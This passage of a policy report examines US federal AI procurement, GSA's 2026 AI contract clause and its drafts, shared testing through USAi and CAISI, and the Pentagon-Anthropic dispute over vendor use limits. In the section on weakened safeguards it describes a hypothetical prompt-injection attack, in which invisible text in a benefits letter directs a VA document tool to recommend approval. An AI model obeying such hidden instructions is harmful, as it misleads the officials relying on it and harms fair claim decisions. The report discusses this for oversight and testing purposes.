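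Agencies also fail to record what they learn about the AI they buy. FEMA staff found that another system, which assessed storm damage from aerial images, had trouble telling types of dwelling apart. They told the vendor but did not document the problem, and FEMA kept using the vendor for another 12 months. Other FEMA staff using the same contract might never have heard about it. FEMA has since retired both systems. None of the four agencies in the detailed review systematically recorded lessons from its AI purchases, though all agreed to start.

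The Pentagon's Maven programme, which uses AI to find potential targets in images, shows that buyers can improve. Its early contracts lacked clear requirements, and officials found they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. Officials have since added performance measures. They also gave small contracts to several vendors and tested the products before committing to larger purchases.

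GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety, so they can't show how common these problems are across the government. The contracts also predate the $1 agreements, but they are good evidence that some large agencies were poorly equipped to check AI products just before GSA made such products much easier to get.

An agency that can't test a product may have to rely on what the vendor discloses. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied how much vendors disclose when governments ask. The GovAI Coalition, a group of mostly state and local governments, has a factsheet with 23 open-ended questions for AI vendors. The researchers scored 39 completed factsheets on a three-point scale and interviewed 19 people from vendors and public agencies.

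Vendors were best at describing what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 factsheets got the top score on that. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data. Twenty-one gave no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a measure of performance. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", but a buyer can learn little from that figure without the test questions. None of the vendors that reported results had used a publicly available dataset, so buyers could not easily compare products.

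The interviews help explain why. The coalition publishes many of the factsheets, and some vendors treated them as advertising. Others feared that competitors would use public records requests to get their methods. Many had built their products on another company's model and did not know how that company had trained it. A federal agency could address the first two problems by requiring disclosure and keeping the answers confidential. To address the third, it would also need information from the model's developer.

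Governments buy some AI products without reviewing them first. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024 for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*. The cities often acquired AI without competitive bidding, and sometimes without any negotiation. Staff used free tools, paid for cheap ones with a government card, accepted donations or joined another government's contract. One pilot cost $5. Many cities treated price as a measure of risk, so a cheap product could avoid the checks that an expensive one would face. In one city, the technology department often learned of these purchases only after staff had made them.

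Asking vendors questions did not always help either. Vendors refused to share accuracy figures for different demographic groups, or to say whether they would train their models on city data. One privacy specialist did not know what level of accuracy to accept. Some cities went ahead with products that failed the cities' own standards, because the employees who reviewed AI had no power to stop a purchase. One IT director who did have that power rejected a product after the vendor called basic performance information "proprietary".

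The city study can't show how often federal vendors refuse to answer, or how many federal purchases go unreviewed. The researchers found participants through personal contacts, large cities were overrepresented, and the interviews took place more than a year before the $1 agreements. The federal government is also a much bigger customer than any city, and it has its own testing body and government-wide rules on AI.

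Some federal purchases have bypassed the point at which the buyer would set conditions. FEMA lost the chance to require testing when it used an existing contract, much as a city does when it joins someone else's. GSA introduced the $1 price by modifying Carahsoft's contract, without a new competition in which it could have scored vendors on safety. A federal agency ordering ChatGPT for $1 still had to follow OMB's rules on using AI, which may be more protection than a city employee with a purchasing card has, but those rules don't require the vendor to provide test results.

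### Shared testing through USAi and CAISI

If most agencies can't test AI well, a central body could do it for them. CDT calls for hands-on testing before each award, which would cost less if agencies could share the results.

GSA has begun to build such a service with USAi, a platform it launched in 2025 where federal employees can try models from several developers before their agencies buy. Bordoloi (2026) reported in June that more than 25 agencies were using it and that GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year. GSA officials told GAO that they run a set of performance tests on leading models and repeat the tests over time, partly to see whether new versions justify their higher prices.

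In March 2026, GSA signed an agreement with CAISI to improve this testing. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI will help develop ways to measure performance, security and functionality in the work federal employees do. The two agencies also plan to produce guidelines for testing before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterwards. These would help an agency like FEMA, whose staff had to work out for themselves what to check.

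The effect of the testing is harder to judge. GAO describes GSA's tests but gives no scores. The announcements of the March agreement include no commitment to publish scores and no requirement that a model pass to stay on USAi or the Schedule. Testing puts little pressure on a vendor if the results aren't published and failing doesn't affect sales. GSA is also in an awkward position because it promotes the products it tests. Its announcement of the agreement describes the goal as helping agencies "adopt AI faster, more securely, and with greater confidence".

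Tillipman's plan for public standards and accredited outside assessors would deal with part of this. Vendors would know what their products had to do, and someone other than GSA would check. GSA's draft AI clause gives the government testing rights, and Tillipman's comments on it add that evaluations need defined criteria and a process for fixing the problems they find. A vendor that failed would then know why and have a chance to fix the problem before losing sales.

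The plan would also help when vendors don't know how their underlying model works. An assessor could test the model once, at the developer, and every company that built on it could use the result. But accreditation needs agreed tests, and NIST's officials say there are no universal ones. The assessors would also need to be independent. If vendors paid them, as they do under FedRAMP, an assessor might hesitate to fail a valuable customer.

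Central testing suits risks that are present wherever agencies use a model, such as weak security or a willingness to help with a cyberattack. It is less useful for finding faults that appear only in a particular job. When FEMA's staff used their damage-assessment system on real disasters, they found that it confused types of dwelling, and they expected it to do worse in regions that its training images did not cover. A general test of the model would probably have missed both problems.

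## GSA's 2026 contract clause and the limits of governing by contract

GSA's AI clause, in force since October 19, 2026, lets agencies test an AI product as their own staff use it, which could reveal faults that a general test of the model misses. Vendors must also tell agencies when a product's safeguards weaken. The clause went through two drafts, the first of which would have stopped vendors from enforcing some of their own safety rules.

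### Three versions of the clause

GSA released the first draft of its AI contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on March 6. After industry and civil liberties groups objected, it published a second draft on June 17. *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, compares the two drafts. GSA received more than 75 further comments, then issued the final text as a class deviation, with formal rulemaking to come later. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, and the law firm Wiley, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), describe what changed.

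| Subject | March 6 draft | June 17 draft | In force since October 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any contract for AI "capabilities" | Large language models that process government data, except in common commercial products or incidental uses | Products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Vendor refusals | No refusals based on the vendor's "discretionary policies" | Ban removed | No reported return of the ban |
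| "Unbiased AI" | Neutrality required; diversity, equity and inclusion named as a "dogma" | Principles kept, reference to diversity removed | Most of the terms removed; "reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |
| Government testing | At any time, with the government's own benchmarks | Kept, but the government must explain a finding of non-compliance | Kept; vendors make best efforts to provide the tools |
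| 72-hour notice | Security incidents | Incidents | Includes material violations of the clause |
| Flow-down | Main contractor answers for every company that provides the AI | Separate duties for four roles in the supply chain | Subcontractors that build or run the model and handle government data |

The June draft exempted language models inside common commercial products such as word processors, but the final text expressly covers document and productivity tools, so it can apply to products like Microsoft Copilot. It does not normally apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally.

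The clause became mandatory for new contracts in October, but contracting officers can choose whether to add it to existing ones. Agencies order chatbots through the Multiple Award Schedule, which GSA planned to update with the clause on November 6, according to Wiley.

### What vendors must report and agencies may test

A vendor has seven calendar days to tell the government about a material change that significantly weakens a model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints. The same deadline applies to changes that increase bias or make the output less accurate or truthful. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the vendor evaluated it and any harm the vendor found. The seven days start when the vendor identifies the change. As Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, agencies may therefore hear about it only after their staff have begun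 using the altered model. A vendor that rarely tests its product may not identify a change for months.

Agencies should get more warning when a vendor replaces a model altogether. The vendor must make reasonable efforts to let agencies try the new version alongside the old one for at least 30 days if it is a major version and 15 days if it is a minor one. If another company controls the model, the vendor only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide access to the replacement.

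The government can also run its own automated tests for safety, truthfulness, bias and other factors. These tests can cover the product as the vendor has configured it for federal users, but many agencies lack the expertise to run them well.

If a test goes badly, the government can suspend use of the product. The June draft allowed a suspension "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", whereas the final clause allows one "at any time", so an agency no longer has to show that a product performs poorly before suspending its use. This lets officials act on a danger they suspect but cannot yet prove. It also gives vendors less protection against a suspension for political reasons.

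### When a developer loosens its safeguards

Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells the VA a tool for analysing documents. The tool relies on another company's model, which the seller uses under a standard online agreement it cannot negotiate. If the model's developer weakened a safeguard that made the model ignore instructions hidden in documents, a claimant could tell the tool to recommend approval by adding a line of invisible text to a letter.

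The developer makes the change on March 1 and keeps the model's name. The VA's documents pass through the developer's servers, so the developer handles government data and the seller must pass the clause on to it. If the developer has accepted the clause, it has until March 8 to report the change, because it knew of the change on March 1.

If the developer has refused, the seller has to find the problem itself. If its tests reveal the change on April 10, it has until April 17 to tell the VA. By then, staff may have used the weaker tool for almost seven weeks. The seller may also have to report that it failed to pass on the clause, since it must tell the contracting officer about a material violation within 72 hours.

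The VA could find the fault sooner by testing the tool with letters that contain hidden instructions. It could then suspend the tool and have staff read the letters again. But the notice duty does not require the developer to restore the safeguard. If the VA is a small part of the developer's business, the seller may have to build its own filter or change models.

The clause did not require anyone to test the model before its release, nor did it require vendors to publish test results or tell the public when safeguards weakened. In its March draft, GSA asked for documents on known limitations and on testing for political bias, but did not mention red-teaming, as OMB's rescinded 2024 memorandum had. The draft's 72-hour incident rule used the definition of an incident in federal information security law, which fits a data breach better than a chatbot that gives dangerous advice.

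### Who should be responsible for the model

Industry mainly complained that GSA had put duties on companies that could not carry them out. Palantir, which sells data platforms that run other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's AI does. It asked GSA to withdraw the rule and argued that the agency had no independent authority to make a government-wide rule. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' association, objected that its members could not guarantee a model's neutrality or force its developer to disclose how the model reached an answer.

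Nvidia argued that the June draft would shut models that anyone can download out of federal contracts, because their developers could not accept flow-down terms. These developers may never learn that a federal contractor uses their models. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) and Will's later report on the final text both report that Nvidia wanted duties to "follow the data, not the model's authorship".

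The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Industry Response to Proposed GSAR Clause 552.239-7001* (2026) made a broader case against the March draft. It warned that terms far from commercial practice would leave the government with special versions of AI products that cost more and were less capable. It objected to tests based on benchmarks that vendors could not see, and to making the main contractor liable for AI it neither owned nor ran. It also said the draft's ban on foreign AI components could rule out widely used open-source software.

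GSA accepted much of this. The final clause ties flow-down to government data, as Nvidia wanted, and requires the main contractor to use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. Contractors don't have to pass on the rules about foreign control for fully open models and open-source components, but this exemption doesn't cover models whose developers publish only the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). A GSA spokesperson said the changes would reduce duplicated work and "improve commercial workability". The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, still thinks some terms could keep companies out of the federal market.

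Nvidia's principle works well for privacy, because a company that never receives government data cannot leak it, but it works less well for safety. If the seller in the VA example ran a downloaded model on its own servers, the developer would have no obligations to the government under the clause, even though the developer had either trained safeguards into the model or left them out. The seller would at least control when to install a new version, so the developer could not change the tool on its own.

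### The "unbiased AI" terms

The most disputed terms came from the White House. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth seeking" and "ideological neutrality". In December, OMB's memorandum M-26-04 added disclosure requirements for vendors and directed agencies to revise their purchasing policies. The Energy Department's AI clause was one result.

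GSA's March draft required AI to be a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" that did not favour "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". If the government ended a contract because the vendor broke these principles, the vendor would have to pay the reasonable costs of removing the system.

Four civil liberties groups argued in joint comments that no company could comply with the draft (CDT, Electronic Frontier Foundation, Protect Democracy Project and Electronic Privacy Information Center, 2026). They wrote that GSA had not defined terms such as "objectivity" and that nobody can measure ideological neutrality. They also found the draft contradictory because it demanded neutrality while naming one set of views as unwelcome. The Chamber of Commerce, which disagrees with these groups on much else, also called the reference to "ideological dogmas" too subjective for a contract.

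The June draft dropped the reference to diversity and gave vendors a chance to fix problems before they owed anything, but critics were not satisfied. EPIC (2026) warned that officials could still choose the benchmark, decide that a model had failed an undefined standard, and end the contract. A developer might change its model to suit the current administration rather than risk losing the contract.

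The final clause drops the list of principles and the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments". Vendors must instead use reasonable efforts to ensure that the model is accurate and objective and acknowledges uncertainty. If the government ends a contract for cause, the vendor's share of the removal costs cannot exceed 25% of the affected order's value.

Tillipman greeted the cuts with "Hallelujah" and said they showed how technically and contractually unworkable the requirement had been. But GSA cannot repeal an executive order. Vendors must still supply documents about the principles on request, and the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, told Will that testing models for bias is worthwhile but that "ideological content" could mean almost anything. Quinn Anex-Ries, a CDT policy analyst, thinks an official could still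 use the accuracy term to pressure a vendor, though with less room than before.

McSherry's objection also matters for safety testing, because the same sentence of the clause allows tests for safety and for ideological content, and the same officials may run both. If vendors come to see the tests as political, they will have less reason to cooperate with the safety tests.

### Purchasing power against vendors' safety limits

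The March draft gave the government a licence to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose". It also barred a system from refusing a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", but added that vendors would not have to retrain their models or alter the weights.

A developer can train a model to refuse a request, or use a separate filter to block the request before the model answers. Read literally, the draft would have allowed trained refusals but required vendors to switch off filters that enforced the vendors' own policies. Filters are also easier to update than trained refusals when a developer discovers a new kind of misuse. The civil liberties groups thought that the two sentences contradicted each other and that vendors would have to provide answers "regardless of potential risk".

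The groups had a related worry about the draft's privacy rules, which limited when a vendor's staff could look at government data. They supported such limits in general but thought these went too far, because a vendor might be unable to do routine safety checks or notice that its model had started to malfunction.

GSA published the draft shortly after what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* called the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to permit "any lawful use" of their products, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, which can exclude a supplier from defence work. The president also told all agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and nearly a dozen quickly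 did.

The Pentagon held that the law, and officials who answer for the military's actions, should determine how it uses AI. The democratic argument for this is good, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. The Chamber of Commerce also backed the aim of letting agencies do their work "without unnecessary constraints from industry".

Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons, and that mass surveillance threatened Americans' rights. The civil liberties groups added that the law has not caught up with what AI can do, so a use can be lawful only because Congress has not considered it. The Chamber objected to GSA's version on commercial grounds, arguing that vendors could become liable when agencies used AI for work it was not designed or tested to do.

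The Pentagon and Anthropic both have reasonable claims about who should set limits on military AI, but the Pentagon's claim does not justify the designation. If the Pentagon disliked Anthropic's terms, it could have ended the agreement and bought from a competitor. Punishing Anthropic across the government also gave other vendors a reason not to set safety limits.

Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and CDT joined the American Civil Liberties Union in a brief supporting the challenge. A court order temporarily blocked the government-wide ban, but it was not a final ruling on whether the ban was lawful. GSA has since renewed its Claude agreement, so civilian agencies can buy the product again.

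GSA had meanwhile retreated from its own version of the policy. The June draft limited the government's licence to the purposes of each contract, and neither Will nor Wiley reports that the final clause restores the ban on refusals. But the final clause overrides any vendor use policy that conflicts with it.

### Why contracts are a poor substitute for public law

Tillipman and Albert Sanchez-Graells, a procurement law scholar at the University of Bristol, doubt that contracts can substitute for public law. Officials and companies negotiate contracts privately, the terms bind only the parties, and the government has to police its own purchases.

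The complaint about secrecy applies less to GSA's clause than to most contracts, because the agency published two drafts, held a public meeting and changed the text in response to comments. It applies more to individual orders. The March draft let an agency and a vendor revise several parts of the clause when they agreed on an order, including the licence and the duty to report weaker guardrails. An agency in a hurry could have given up the reporting duty without telling the public.

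The second complaint is harder to answer. A veteran who loses a benefit because of a faulty document tool is not a party to the contract and generally could not enforce its safety terms. A developer that sells nothing to the government, directly or through others, has no duties under the clause, even though its model could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

Self-policing is a problem because the agency that has to suspend a failing tool is often the one that wanted it, and suspension might embarrass the officials who chose it. The government can also have interests that conflict with safety, as its treatment of Anthropic showed, and a buyer that wants fewer limits on an AI system has little reason to enforce them.

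The best defense of governing by contract is that it is available now. GSA took less than eight months to go from its first draft to a clause in force, while Congress has passed no general law on the safety of frontier models. Some states have acted. In November 2026, New York's attorney general set up a unit to enforce the state's AI safety laws, including its Responsible AI Safety Education Act. But because contract terms can be changed so quickly, they are also fragile. GSA dropped the ban on refusals in about three months, and it can rescind or replace the current deviation without a vote in Congress.

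Three proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models whether or not the government buys them, which a contract cannot do, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). They are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, which could help people who have no remedy under GSA's clause.

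None of the three is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start even if Congress passed it. Until then, agencies can use contracts to require vendors to share test results and warn them promptly. Agencies would have to add the test-results requirement themselves, because GSA's clause does not require vendors to test a model before releasing it.
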